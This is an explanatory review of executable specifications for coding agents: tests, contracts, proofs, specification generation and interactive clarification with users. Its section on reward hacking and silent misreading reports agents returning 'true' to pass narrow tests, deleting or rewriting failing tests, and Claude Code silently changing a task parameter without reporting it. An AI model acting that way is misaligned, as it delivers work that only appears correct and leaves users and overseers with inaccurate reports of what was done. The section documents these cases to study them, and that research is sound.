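# Executable specifications as a way to tell coding agents what is wanted

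## What an executable specification is

An executable specification states what a program must do in a form that a machine can check. Most requests for software are not in that form, and *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the request "Remove duplicates from a list" to show the problem this causes. The person asking may want to keep one copy of each number, so that [1,2,3,2,4] becomes [1,2,3,4], or to remove every number that repeats, so that the same list becomes [1,3,4]. A human programmer would know which from the surrounding work, or ask. A language model relies on patterns in its training data and typically writes a one-line function that keeps one copy of each number. The function runs and looks right, but it is wrong for anyone who wanted the second result. A single checkable line stating that [1,2,3,2,4] must give [1,3,4] would let a computer reject that function.

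Reading the code used to be the usual way to catch such a mistake. That is harder to rely on with coding agents, AI systems such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that write, run and revise code over many steps with little human review. It is hard to tell how far people have stopped reading code. In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, only 48% of developers said they always verify AI-generated code before committing it. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, describes a team at StrongDM whose rules forbid humans to write or review code. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that mandatory human review is a dead end because it neither gives meaningful assurance nor keeps up with the volume of code. Osmani (2026) takes a more moderate view in *The Code Nobody Reads*, arguing that every change still needs some review and a person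 who owns the decision to ship it, but that a human no longer has to read every line carefully.

Most of this is argument, or one company's account of itself. Still, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) observes that if people do stop reading the code, oversight rests on the automated test suite alone. The user then gets whatever the tests accept, so the tests need to capture the user's intent, meaning what the person wants the program to do, including what they did not say.

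### Forms of specification

The common forms differ in how many inputs they cover. A *test* fixes the right answer for a single input, like the line about [1,2,3,2,4] above. A *property-based test* states a general rule, such as that no number which occurs twice in the input may occur in the output, and a tool tries the rule on many generated lists. A *contract* attaches conditions to the code: preconditions must hold when a function is called, postconditions when it returns, and invariants along the way, for example on every pass through a loop. If the program checks its contract as it runs, the contract covers every input the program receives. A *refinement type* is a type narrowed by a logical condition, such as the integers greater than zero, and a checker confirms before the program runs that no permitted input can lead to a violation. A *proof* is a machine-checkable argument that the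 code meets its contract on every input the preconditions permit.

Lahiri distinguishes the specification, which describes what the code should do, from verification, which establishes that the code does it. Strictly, then, a proof is a way of checking a specification rather than a specification itself. The same postcondition can be verified in several ways. A developer can run it on a few chosen inputs, which takes little effort but leaves all other inputs unexamined. The program can evaluate it on every call in production, which slows the program and catches an error only after it has happened. Or someone can prove it for all inputs, which requires richer specifications and better tools. In Dafny, a language with built-in contracts and proof checking, the tool turns the program and its contract into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, an automatic procedure that decides whether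 any values satisfy such formulas.

Lahiri also arranges specifications on a spectrum by how much of the wanted behaviour they pin down. Tests pin down the least. Next are code contracts, which are assertions that any mainstream language can evaluate at run time. Then come logical contracts, written in languages such as Dafny, Verus and F*. These can range over infinitely many values, so checking them takes a verifier and can't be done by running the program. At the far end are domain-specific languages, small notations for one kind of task, in which the specification is so complete that a tool generates the program from it. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, in which AI agents translate the prose standards for network messages into such a notation and a compiler then produces the code that reads the messages. 3DGen has produced verified readers for 20 formats.

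Specifications at one level can help with those at another, since tests can expose a bad postcondition and a postcondition can guide the search for the invariants that a proof needs. But much of what developers call spec-driven development falls outside the spectrum. GitHub's Spec Kit, for example, organises an agent's work around requirements written in natural language, so no tool can check code against them mechanically. StrongDM's "scenarios" are a borderline case. They are user stories, often stored outside the codebase. A language model checks the software against them, but the result is only an estimate of how often the software would satisfy the user.

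### The programs a user would accept

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses sets of programs to make the difficulties easier to state. U is the set of all programs the user would accept, and S is the set of programs that satisfy the specification. U usually contains more than one program. For example, if someone wants a script that uses git to copy a code repository onto a server, they may accept either a script that installs git first or one that relies on git already being there.

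A specification is *sound* if it accepts every program the user would accept (U ⊆ S). It is *complete* if it rejects every program the user would reject (S ⊆ U). A test suite that requires one exact error message is unsound if the user doesn't care about the wording. The Dafny postcondition "ensures true" is sound but useless, since any program satisfies it; a specification that weak is called *vacuous*.

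A *verifier*, the program that decides whether code meets its formal specification for every allowed input, establishes only that a program is in S. The user wants to know that it is in U, which follows only if the specification is complete, meaning that S lies inside U. Completeness therefore matters most to someone who does not intend to read the code, because an incomplete specification lets bad programs pass, while an unsound one rejects good programs, which somebody will probably notice. Researchers can estimate both properties from sample inputs and outputs, but Councilman and colleagues stress that only the user can make the final judgment about whether a program belongs to U, because only the user knows the intent. They also expect S to be larger than U in most cases, since people leave things out of their requests.

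The word "sound" also has other meanings in this area. A sound *verifier* never passes a program that breaks its specification, but this doesn't help when the specification is as weak as "ensures true", which any result satisfies. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines soundness and completeness relative to an existing program. The specification must allow everything the program does and nothing else, so under this definition a specification that describes a bug exactly is both sound and complete.

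For the user who wants duplicates removed, Lahiri gives a two-line postcondition. One line, `assert all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)` in Python, requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input. The other requires every number that occurs exactly once in the input to be in the result. For the input [1,2,3,2,4], the postcondition rejects [1,2,3,4], because 2 occurs twice in the input, and accepts [1,3,4]. It also accepts [4,3,1,1], because neither line restricts the order of the output or how often a number may appear in it.

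Someone who asked for duplicates to be removed is unlikely to accept a list that contains 1 twice. So some programs are in S but not in U, which is *under-specification*, the failure of completeness. Whether [4,3,1] is also a fault depends on the person. If order does not matter to them, programs that shuffle the list also belong to U, and the postcondition correctly allows them.

The gap is easy to close in this case by requiring the result to equal the input list with every repeated number removed and the order unchanged. This defines the behaviour completely, but for a function this small, a full specification is more or less the program itself. The hope is that for larger programs the specification stays shorter than the implementation, or at least easier to judge.

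Preconditions, like postconditions, can leave gaps in a specification. In a Dafny example from Huang and colleagues, a function is meant to return the largest number in an array, but the postcondition requires only that the result be no smaller than any element, so 100 is a valid answer for [3,1,4,1,5]. The precondition requires the array to be non-empty, so the function may return anything when the array is empty. A stricter precondition makes a specification weaker, because it constrains the program on fewer inputs.

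### Reward hacking and silent misreading

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a check without achieving what its designers wanted it to measure. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) traces the problem to rewards that capture only part of the objective, so that training reinforces any behaviour that earns the reward, whether or not it solves the task. The agent exploits the region of S that lies outside U. McCarthy recounts that agents at StrongDM soon began using "return true" to pass narrow tests. In the duplicates example, if the only check is the single test on [1,2,3,2,4], a function that always returns [1,3,4] will pass. Lahiri's postcondition rules that out on other inputs, but it accepts a function that empties the input list in place and then returns an empty list, if its two lines run afterwards on the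 emptied list, because neither list then contains anything that could violate them.

Some hacks enlarge S instead of finding a way into it, as when an agent deletes or rewrites a failing test. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the scoring rule from gaps in the environment around it, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. The distinction is useful mainly because the two need different fixes. A better specification won't prevent an agent from editing tests it has permission to edit.

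A hacked program may even lie inside U. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) counts it as reward hacking when an agent looks up the original human fix for a bug and submits that. This does little harm to the person who needed the bug fixed, but it harms whoever used the result to train the agent or judge its skill. The paper distinguishes hacking from an ordinary false pass, in which weak or misaligned tests accept a wrong program without any such shortcut. The finished code doesn't always show which of these happened. Zhao and colleagues count it as hacking, whatever the motive, when an agent scores lower on *held-out tests*, which it never sees, than on the visible tests.

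*Silent misreading* starts earlier, when the agent misunderstands U. It then writes a program that faithfully implements the wrong idea, and does not mention that it made a choice. Councilman and colleagues found a clear case in Ansible, a language for configuring remote machines. They asked for a program to copy a file from one path to another, meaning within the remote machine. All six models they tried wrote code that copied the file from the controlling computer to the remote one, so asking another model for a second opinion would not have helped.

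*Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (Inguglia, 2026) calls an unreported change in the meaning of an instruction "silent reinterpretation". Claude Code and Codex were each told to plant 100 artificial signals in detector noise, with strengths between 7 and 50, and recover them with a detection threshold of 8. Codex took the range literally and missed one signal, which came out at 7.97. Claude Code raised the lower limit to 8 without reporting it and found all 100. Both runs met the written success criterion, a detection rate above 80%, so the criterion did not reveal the change. Two runs of one pipeline are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the case shows that a misreading can improve the score.

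An executable specification catches a misreading only if it comes from a correct idea of U. A function that keeps one copy of each number fails if the user supplies the test that [1,2,3,2,4] must give [1,3,4]. But if the agent writes the specification from its own misreading, S contains the same mistake and the program passes. No program satisfies both readings of "remove duplicates", so a proof that the code keeps one copy of each number is also a proof that it is wrong for the user who wanted [1,3,4].

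Requests often leave a lot unspecified. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from paid freelance software jobs and gave agents the incomplete opening request. The model GPT-5.6 Luna delivered software that passed all acceptance tests on 6% of the tasks when it could ask nothing, on 49% when it could question a simulated client first, and on 75% when it had the complete requirements. Part of the improvement from 6% came from learning the input and output formats that the tests need, which the client's answers also supplied, rather than from learning the client's intent. Even with the complete requirements, the model failed on 25% of the tasks, so an agent can have the right requirements and still write a program that does not meet them.

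*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a habit between misreading and hacking, which it calls specification satisficing. The agent considers a choice that meets the requirement, then settles on another that does not, for a reason it finds acceptable. In one of the paper's cases, the task was to repair failed fields in a data record "while preserving structured fields". The agent first planned to change only the failed fields, then chose a simpler merge that could overwrite good ones, and noted in its reasoning that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests. The case is hard to classify as either misreading or hacking because the agent understood U correctly, then reasoned its way to a choice that didn't satisfy it.

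Asking the agent to look for its own mistakes helps little here. On 113 long tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, a standard self-criticism loop raised the share of tasks solved from 44% to 46%, about the size of the variation between runs. Wang and Zhang reached 50% by asking the agent, before it wrote any code, to advise the task's writers on where their description would need to change, and then to check each of its reported choices against the original wording.

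## Turning a request into a specification

Few users will write postconditions themselves, so most research uses a language model to write them. The model receives the request, often with the surrounding code, and generates formal statements. A filter then discards any statement that fails to compile or contradicts a known example of correct behaviour, and the remaining statements become the specification.

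The request to remove duplicates shows why the procedure needs a filter. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) report that GPT-4 wrote a postcondition for each reading of the request. One, `len(set(numbers)) == len(set(return_list))`, requires the result to contain as many different numbers as the input, which fits a function that keeps one copy of each. The other requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input. If the user supplies [1,3,4] as the right answer for [1,2,3,2,4], the first postcondition compares four different numbers with three and fails, so the filter discards it. Both postconditions compile, so without an example the filter has no basis for choosing between them.

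### What models propose

Endres and colleagues tested how well language models propose postconditions for 164 short Python problems, each with a description, a reference solution and hundreds of tests. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the open model StarChat wrote ten postconditions per problem under each of four prompts. Each prompt asked for either a full postcondition or a simple one covering a single aspect of the behaviour, and either included or omitted the reference solution. The researchers counted a postcondition as correct if the reference solution satisfied it on every test. They measured its strength by the share of buggy programs it rejected.

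Given only the description, GPT-4 wrote correct postconditions more often when asked for simple ones (77%) than for full ones (63%). But the correct simple ones rejected only 52% of the buggy programs on average, against 85% for the correct full ones. One problem was to replace spaces with underscores and long runs of spaces with a hyphen. GPT-4's full postcondition got the rule wrong, while its simple one required only that no spaces remain. In a sample of 900 postconditions, the most common element was a check that the result has the right type, which rejected about a quarter of the buggy programs on average.

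The same researchers then used Defects4J, a collection of past bugs from Java projects that includes the code before and after each repair. GPT-4 and StarChat wrote postconditions for the affected functions, mainly from the documentation comments in the source file. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it held on the repaired code in every test and failed on the buggy code in at least one. For example, one comment described a parameter as the number of characters to display per line. From this, GPT-4 wrote a check that no line exceeds that width, which exposed a bug that made lines too long.

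The postconditions caught 64 of 525 bugs, or about one in eight. That total covers forty attempts per function, ten for each combination of two models and two prompts. The best single setup, GPT-4 with the buggy code in its prompt, caught 47 bugs, or 9%. Only 39% of the postconditions in that setup both compiled and held on the repaired code. The researchers could identify these because they had the repaired code, but a developer with only the buggy version would have to work out whether each failed assertion came from a bug in the code or a bad postcondition.

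*Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) attributes many bad specifications to asking a model for the whole specification at once. Its system builds the specification from the top down. In one example, a bomb on a grid clears every wall in its row and column, and the program must determine whether a single bomb can clear every wall on the grid. The model, GPT-4.1-mini, first writes the overall rule: a yes answer must come with a valid position that clears every wall, and a no answer is correct only if no such position exists. "Valid position" and "clears every wall" are initially left in English. In later rounds the model formalises each of them, adding further pieces such as "is a wall" when needed. It writes three candidates per round, and the search continues from the one with the fewest pieces still in English.

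Lee and Heo counted a specification as good if it accepted every correct answer in the tests and rejected more than half of a set of wrong ones, which they made by shuffling answers between inputs. (Their uses of "sound" and "complete" are the reverse of Lahiri's.) On 127 competition problems, 59 of Expecto's specifications were good, compared with 24 for the better of the two prompts from Endres and colleagues. On the 164 easier Python problems, the gap was smaller, at 103 to 86. Expecto's search took about 27 model calls per competition problem, while a single-step version needed three or four.

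Working top-down, without the search over several candidates, mostly replaced broken specifications with weak ones. When the model wrote the whole specification in one step, 88 of the 127 failed on both counts. Working top-down cut that to 5, but the number of good specifications rose only from 26 to 43. The number that accepted all the correct answers but also most of the wrong ones rose from 11 to 71.

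### What the filter can remove

Expecto also applies its filter to unfinished specifications. Suppose the model defines a valid position by counting rows and columns from 0, but the puzzle counts from 1. The user's example is a one-cell grid, where the right answer is to place the bomb at (1,1). Expecto puts these values into the overall rule and treats the unfinished "clears every wall" as a placeholder that the SMT solver can fill in any way. The rule now requires 0 ≤ 1 < 1, which is false whatever fills the placeholder. The solver reports that the formula cannot be satisfied, and the model receives the error before writing the rest of the specification.

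Three examples per problem raised the number of good specifications on the competition problems from 40 to 59, so a little effort from the user helps a lot. Even without examples, the solver can discard a specification that nothing satisfies or that everything satisfies.

Users normally supply examples of correct behaviour, though, and these can expose a specification that is too strict but not one that is too weak, since a weak one accepts them all. This probably explains why Expecto's remaining faulty specifications tend to be too weak. Of its 127 specifications for the competition problems, 51 accepted every correct answer but failed to reject most wrong ones. Weak specifications were more common on real Java code from Defects4J, where for 401 of 501 methods Expecto's specification accepted the correct behaviour but missed the bug. It caught the bug without rejecting correct behaviour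 for 42 methods, compared with 14 for the better of the earlier prompts.

Existing code can take the place of the user's examples. *ClassInvGen* (Sun, Agashe and colleagues, 2025) generates class invariants, which are conditions that must hold for an object before and after every call to its public methods. In one kind of balanced search tree, for instance, the two branches below any node may differ in height by at most one. GPT-4o reads a C++ class and writes candidate invariants along with sequences of method calls. The tool inserts each invariant at the start and end of every public method, runs the calls, has the model repair any invariants that fail, and discards those that still fail after three attempts.

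On nine standard data structures, this raised the share of invariants that passed a separate set of unit tests from 77% to 100%. A harder trial used a class of more than 1,600 lines from Z3, a widely used SMT solver. One of Z3's main authors reviewed the 56 generated invariants and found 11 distinct ones that were correct and useful. These included both invariants the developers had written, which Sun and colleagues had hidden from the model. Of the others, two were wrong and the rest were repeats or of little use.

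The method assumes that the code is correct. Sun and colleagues repaired a few bugs in their nine data structures before they began. If they had left a bug in, an invariant that correctly described the intended behaviour would have failed whenever the calls triggered the bug, and the filter would have discarded it. ClassInvGen's invariants therefore cannot show whether newly written code does what the user asked. They are better suited to protecting working code from later changes, and they caught 118 of 1,057 small artificial changes to the code that the unit tests had missed.

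A filter can't distinguish a rule from a coincidence in its examples either. Sun and colleagues also ran Daikon, an older tool that infers invariants from program runs. It reported that a vector's elements are always in increasing order, because the tests happened to add them that way.

A third source of examples is another program. In *3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024), the system for network messages that Lahiri places at the far end of the spectrum, the specification lists a message's fields, their sizes and their permitted values. The generated C code comes with a proof that it accepts exactly the messages the specification describes, so a misreading of the standard can enter only through the specification. A developer could easily forget, for instance, that network protocols usually put the most significant byte of a number first, and the proof would then hold for code that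 misreads the number.

Agents built on GPT-4 read the published standard and draft the specification. A solver then generates packets that exercise its different branches, and Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, labels each packet valid or invalid. Disagreements between the specification and the labels go back to the agents. For 9 of the 20 formats, the agents reached a specification that matched all of Wireshark's labels. Fakhoury and colleagues traced the 11 failures to Wireshark, which does not fully enforce the standards. For example, the standard for one audio and video protocol gives its version number as 2, and the agents kept requiring a 2 while Wireshark accepted other numbers. Two of the researchers read the standards and corrected the labels by hand. The agents then had at least one passing specification for all 20 formats, a result that depends on those manual corrections.

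Experts had already written specifications for seven of the formats, so a solver could search for packets on which the expert and generated versions disagreed. Two pairs were equivalent. In three, the expert version was wrong, and the project has since merged the corrections. In the remaining two, TCP and IPv4, the generated specification had passed every test but lacked constraints that the experts had included. When Fakhoury and colleagues drew new tests from the experts' IPv4 specification, the agents produced a specification equivalent to it.

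### What a proof about a request assumes

Councilman and colleagues use the sets U and S to describe what it would take to get from a plain-language request to a program known to be correct. A translator turns the user's description into a formal query, which defines S, and a verifier finds a program in S. If the description is good and the translation faithful, the query rules out nothing the user wants. Any fault the user still finds with a program in S must then involve something the query left unspecified, such as who owns a newly created file. The system therefore lists the details of the program's behavior that the query didn't specify, and the user accepts or rejects them.

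The weak point is the translation from request to query. Councilman and colleagues assume a translator that returns the query best matching the description, and in their experiments they wrote the queries by hand. If the query misstates the request, a program can be wrong in a way that never appears on the list of choices, because the query requires the error. To guard against this, they use a query language close enough to English for the user to read and approve, as in `move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"`. A hand-built knowledge base supplies details the user may not know, such as what a package is called on a given operating system.

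Given correct queries, the verifier filtered out most incorrect programs. Six models wrote 1,260 Ansible programs for 21 tasks, and only 334 were correct. The verifier accepted 277 of those and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones, so 80% of the accepted programs were correct, compared with 27% of all the programs.

Of the 70 incorrect programs that the verifier accepted, 49 came from the request to copy a file within the remote machine, which all six models had misread. The verifier accepted them because they would give the right result if the controlling computer had the same file. It listed that assumption in its output, where a user could have read and rejected it. The experiment didn't include this step, so the programs passed even though someone had written the query with the right meaning in mind.

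### Keeping the specification in prose

GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro don't translate requirements into a formal specification. According to Lee and Heo, both use the written requirements only as part of the model's prompt. Lahiri says Spec Kit's approach makes it easier to trace code back to a requirement. Prose can also express requirements that are awkward to formalise, and the user can read it without learning a notation. However, the user gives up mechanical checking.

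One way round this is to have a model do the checking. Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, try this for memory safety in C programs, which covers errors such as using a block of memory after releasing it. For each function, a model writes short structured records of what the function needs and does, for example that a pointer "must not have been previously freed". It starts with the functions that call no others and works up to their callers, so it always has the records of the functions being called. It then judges whether each function respects the records of the functions it calls. Li and Song keep the records in English because models, having learned from so much prose and code, may handle it more reliably than a rigid formal notation.

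They compared this with conventional verifiers on 2,786 cases from a software verification competition. The totals below add up their results for three groups of programs.

| Checker | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Missed violations | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prose specifications | 2,428 | 354 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, prose specifications | 2,391 | 230 | 165 | 0 |
| CPAchecker, conventional | 2,539 | 0 | 0 | 247 |
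| Symbiotic, conventional | 2,483 | 0 | 2 | 301 |

The prose method gave a verdict on every case, but CPAchecker gave more correct verdicts. The method looks better on programs that manipulate data structures, which account for all but one of CPAchecker's undecided cases. On these programs, Sonnet 4.6 was right on 573 of 828 cases and CPAchecker on 582. But CPAchecker marks the cases it could not settle, while nothing distinguishes Sonnet's 255 errors from its correct answers.

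Li and Song also ran three models on a slightly smaller set of cases, with and without the written records. Over all the runs, the records cut missed violations from 301 to 216 but raised false alarms from 863 to 948, so the total number of errors stayed the same. That is still an improvement if a missed violation does more harm than a false alarm, as it usually does in safety work.

Neither comparison shows whether prose or formal specifications capture a user's request better. One concerned memory safety, which means the same thing for every program, and in the other the models inferred their records from the code without any request. A direct test would give agents the same requests with each kind of specification and have the requesters judge the resulting programs. Such evidence is hard to find, so the cases for and against Spec Kit and Kiro still rest mostly on argument.

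### The same misreading twice

When one model writes both the specification and the code, an ambiguity that misleads it once is likely to mislead it again. Suppose the model misreads one request in ten at each step. If the misreadings were independent, it would get both the specification and the code wrong on one request in a hundred, and even then the two errors might differ, so the check could catch them. But if a habit from training causes both misreadings, the model can make the same mistake in both on as many as one request in ten, and the code passes its check each time. A second model may share the habit, as in the file-copying task.

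This is more an argument than a measured result. The nearest data come from the buggy programs that Endres and colleagues used to measure postcondition strength. GPT-3.5 wrote all of these programs, some as genuine attempts that failed and others with a deliberate error. Model-written postconditions rejected a smaller share of the failed attempts than of the programs with deliberate errors. GPT-3.5's full postconditions, written from the description alone, rejected 62% of the failed attempts and 72% of all the buggy programs, while GPT-4's rejected 81% and 85%.

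These results are only weak evidence that GPT-3.5 tended to miss its own errors in particular. With the prompt for simple postconditions, the two models' scores fell by about the same amount, and unplanted mistakes may just be subtler than planted ones. The scores also cover only postconditions that the reference solution satisfies. A postcondition that shared a misreading with the code would usually reject the reference solution, so the averages leave out the cases that matter most here.

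A model that sees the code before it writes the specification may copy the code's mistakes. When Endres and colleagues included the reference solution in the prompt, more of the postconditions reimplemented it. This is harmless when the reference is correct, but a postcondition that reimplements an agent's faulty code would pass despite the fault. Models don't always copy the code they see, though. On Defects4J, GPT-4 caught 47 bugs when it saw the buggy code and 35 when it didn't, perhaps partly because seeing the code helped it write postconditions that compiled.

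A shared misreading is easier to catch with information from outside the model, such as an example from the user, a check by an independent program, or the user's approval of the specification.

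## Confirming with the user what was meant

A user can help settle a specification by answering yes or no about concrete examples, without writing the specification or reading all of it. If the system asks whether [1,2,3,2,4] should become [1,2,3,4], a user who wants every copy of any repeated number removed will say no, which rules out every program that returns [1,2,3,4] for that input. How much a few answers settle depends mostly on how the system picks its examples.

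### Asking where programs disagree

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, which asks the user about tests that candidate programs disagree on. A language model writes a batch of candidate programs for the request and a batch of candidate tests, each pairing an input with an expected output. TiCoder runs every test on every program and shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly. The user answers yes, no or undefined to whether the expected output is correct. After a yes, TiCoder removes the programs that give a different output, and after a no, it removes those that give the expected output. "Undefined" means the function has no proper answer for the input, as with the square root of −4, and TiCoder removes nothing. It then ranks the tests again using only the remaining programs, and continues until it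 runs out of tests or reaches a set number of questions.

If p programs pass a test and f fail it, the test's score is min(p, f) / max(p, f). An even split scores 1, and either answer from the user then removes half the programs. A test scores 0 if all the programs pass it or all fail it.

Suppose the model writes 16 programs for "Remove duplicates from a list". Eight keep the first copy of each number. Five remove every copy of any number that repeats, and one of these five also sorts its output. The other three drop a number only when it comes directly after an equal one, so they leave [1,2,3,2,4] unchanged. The user wants every copy of any repeated number removed and the remaining numbers kept in order.

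| Proposed test | Pass | Fail | Score | User's answer | Programs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3,2,4] gives [1,2,3,4] | 8 | 8 | 1 | No | 8 |
| [1,2,3,2,4] gives [1,3,4] | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | Yes | 5 |
| [3,1,2] gives [3,1,2] | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | Yes | 4 |

Two answers from the user establish which interpretation was meant, and a third rules out the program that sorts. The user also gets approved tests that can stay with the code and catch later mistakes.

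In a second version of TiCoder, the user corrects a wrong test by typing the right output. Typing [1,3,4] at the first question would have removed 11 of the 16 programs. A yes or no carries less information, since k such answers can distinguish at most 2^k readings of a request. Five answers can distinguish at most 32 readings, but a request with ten independent two-way ambiguities has 1,024 readings and needs at least ten answers.

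### What the answers achieved

Fakhoury and colleagues tried this on 15 programmers. Six worked in industry and nine in academia, though Lahiri describes them as professional developers. Each participant did three short Python tasks. In each task, they decided which of five programs, if any, did what the task description asked, and they could run the code. On one task they saw all five programs straight away. On another they first answered yes or no about two tests, and on the third they first supplied the correct outputs for two tests. Their answers on these two tasks removed some of the five programs.

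Participants judged the code correctly 40% of the time without the tests and 84% of the time with the yes-or-no questions. When they supplied outputs, they were correct 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than 40%. Self-reported cognitive load fell from 45 out of 100 to 28 with the yes-or-no questions and 30 with the outputs. Average time also fell, from 328 seconds to 284 with the questions and 254 with the outputs, but those differences could be due to chance.

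Some of the improvement must come from having a shorter list to choose from. But correct answers still left three or four programs, so a random pick would be right at most 33% of the time, compared with 20% for five programs. The tests therefore probably also helped people understand the task. One task involved an "increasing contiguous subsequence", and participants without tests struggled to phrase their questions about it until they made up an example.

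Each of these percentages is based on only 15 judgements across three benchmark problems. The difference between 40% and 84% is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but its true size is very uncertain. The setup was also favourable, because Fakhoury and colleagues put a correct program in every list and chose tests that would each remove one or two wrong ones. The study therefore can't show how often a real session would offer a correct program or such useful tests. The participants also took their intent from a written description, whereas someone starting their own project may not have decided yet what should happen in an unusual case.

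Users also make mistakes. In one task, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the right answer for [1,2,4,6] was 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output approved it, but half of those who had to supply the output themselves wrote 3. Such an answer removes every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a question.

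A test on more problems used each problem's reference solution, in place of a user, to answer the questions. On the 427 short problems of the MBPP benchmark, the first program GPT-4-32k offered was right 67% of the time with no questions, 82% after one yes-or-no question, and 84% after five. For the older model text-davinci-003, the figures were 49%, 68% and 78%. The results with questions are upper bounds, because a real user may misread a question and answer it wrongly.

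Running the test on the programs also worked better than putting it in the model's prompt. GPT-4-32k reached 78% with one test in its prompt and 81% when the prompt included all the tests later used to grade it. An earlier paper on TiCoder, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), reports that the first test proposed matched the intent on 61% of MBPP problems. Users of that version would have had to reject the first test more than a third of the time, so they could not safely approve it without reading it.

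### When every program is wrong

For 13% of the MBPP problems, none of GPT-4-32k's 100 programs was correct, so no answer from the user could have led to a correct one. If all the programs share one misreading, TiCoder's scoring also can't pick out a test that would reveal it. Every test scores 0, including one that encodes the right reading, because all the programs fail that one. This would happen with the file-copying request that all six of Councilman and colleagues' models misread, if one of those models wrote all the candidates. Showing the user at least one example even when the programs agree would be an easy precaution.

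Yes-or-no answers can also select a wrong interpretation by elimination. Suppose the user in the example had wanted to keep the last copy of each number, so that [1,2,3,2,4] becomes [1,3,2,4]. They would have answered no to the first two questions, and the three programs that drop only adjacent repeats would have remained, although the user never approved what they do. If the user had typed the correct output instead, all 16 programs would have failed and the problem would have been obvious.

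More candidates make a shared misreading less likely, but Lahiri notes that sampling enough of them takes a lot of computation for large blocks of code. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, avoid sampling by listing every candidate up to a certain size. Their candidates are formulas about sequences of events, such as a rule that a robot must deliver one object before picking up another. The learner keeps all the formulas that fit the user's answers so far. It compares its current best formula with a rival, constructs a sequence that one allows and the other forbids, and asks the user whether that sequence is acceptable. For the robot, the sequence "pick up, pick up, deliver" separates the right rule from a looser one that only requires a delivery eventually. If no sequence separates two formulas, they mean the same thing and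 the learner drops one without asking.

Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target formulas, with up to 5.1 million candidates. When it compared the current formula with every rival, it found all 36. It needed 6.2 questions on average after ten initial labelled sequences, and fewer when an environment limited which sequences were possible. Hints in plain language, such as "the object should be delivered after a pickup", cut the number of questions by up to 16%. When the learner used hints only to decide which rivals to try first, wrong hints never stopped it from finding the target.

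This removes the problem of shared misreadings as long as the intended rule is on the list. It won't be if the rule needs a longer formula or mentions an event nobody included. Also, the user in these experiments was a program that always labelled the sequences correctly. And nobody can list every program of useful length, so the method suits short rules about behaviour better than whole applications.

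### Whether agents ask

TiCoder and the learner by Roy and Huang ask questions because their procedures require it. A coding agent often has to notice for itself that something is missing from its instructions. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested this with an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from software projects, and found that models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones. An agent with that weakness will sometimes guess when it should ask, or ask unnecessarily. The user must also be able to answer the question, which *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies separately from how much the answer would help.

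Data from real use show that agents ask for clarification, but not whether they ask often enough. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped on its own, 35% of the stops were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request. These figures leave out the cases that matter most here, in which the agent misreads a request and carries on without asking. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and Claude itself did the classifying.

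In their freelance tasks, Li and colleagues told agents to question a simulated client before writing code. The results therefore show how much agents can learn by asking, but give little evidence about whether they would have asked unprompted. The share of finished projects that passed all their tests ranged from 39% to 67% across nine models, with GPT-6 Astra the best. After the conversation, Li and colleagues also questioned a separate copy of each agent about 512 individual requirements. When the agent explained a requirement correctly, its code met that requirement 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 34% to 68% when the explanation was wrong.

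Agents sometimes misunderstood the client's answers. They wrongly described 3% to 6% of the requirements that the opening request left out and the client later explained in full. So it may be worth having an agent explain the requirements back to the client before it starts, since a wrong explanation is a fairly good warning of wrong code.

Some requirements also come up only after any opening round of questions. Li and colleagues examined the real conversations between clients and freelancers behind these tasks. On average, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later. Clients may have left some of those out because nobody asked, but others may not have occurred to them until they saw the work in progress.

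### Whether people notice errors in a specification

Instead of answering questions, the user could read the whole specification and approve it. This assumes that people notice when a specification is wrong, and the evidence for that is poor. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers that described specifications in temporal logic as interpretable to humans. None had tested that claim on anyone other than its own authors.

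Siu and colleagues then tested 62 people, 13 of whom said they were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw the starting position of a game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's moves. They had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could meet it. They were right 45% of the time. The first answer was correct for half of the specifications, so someone who always chose it would have scored about 50%.

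The participants tended to approve the specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

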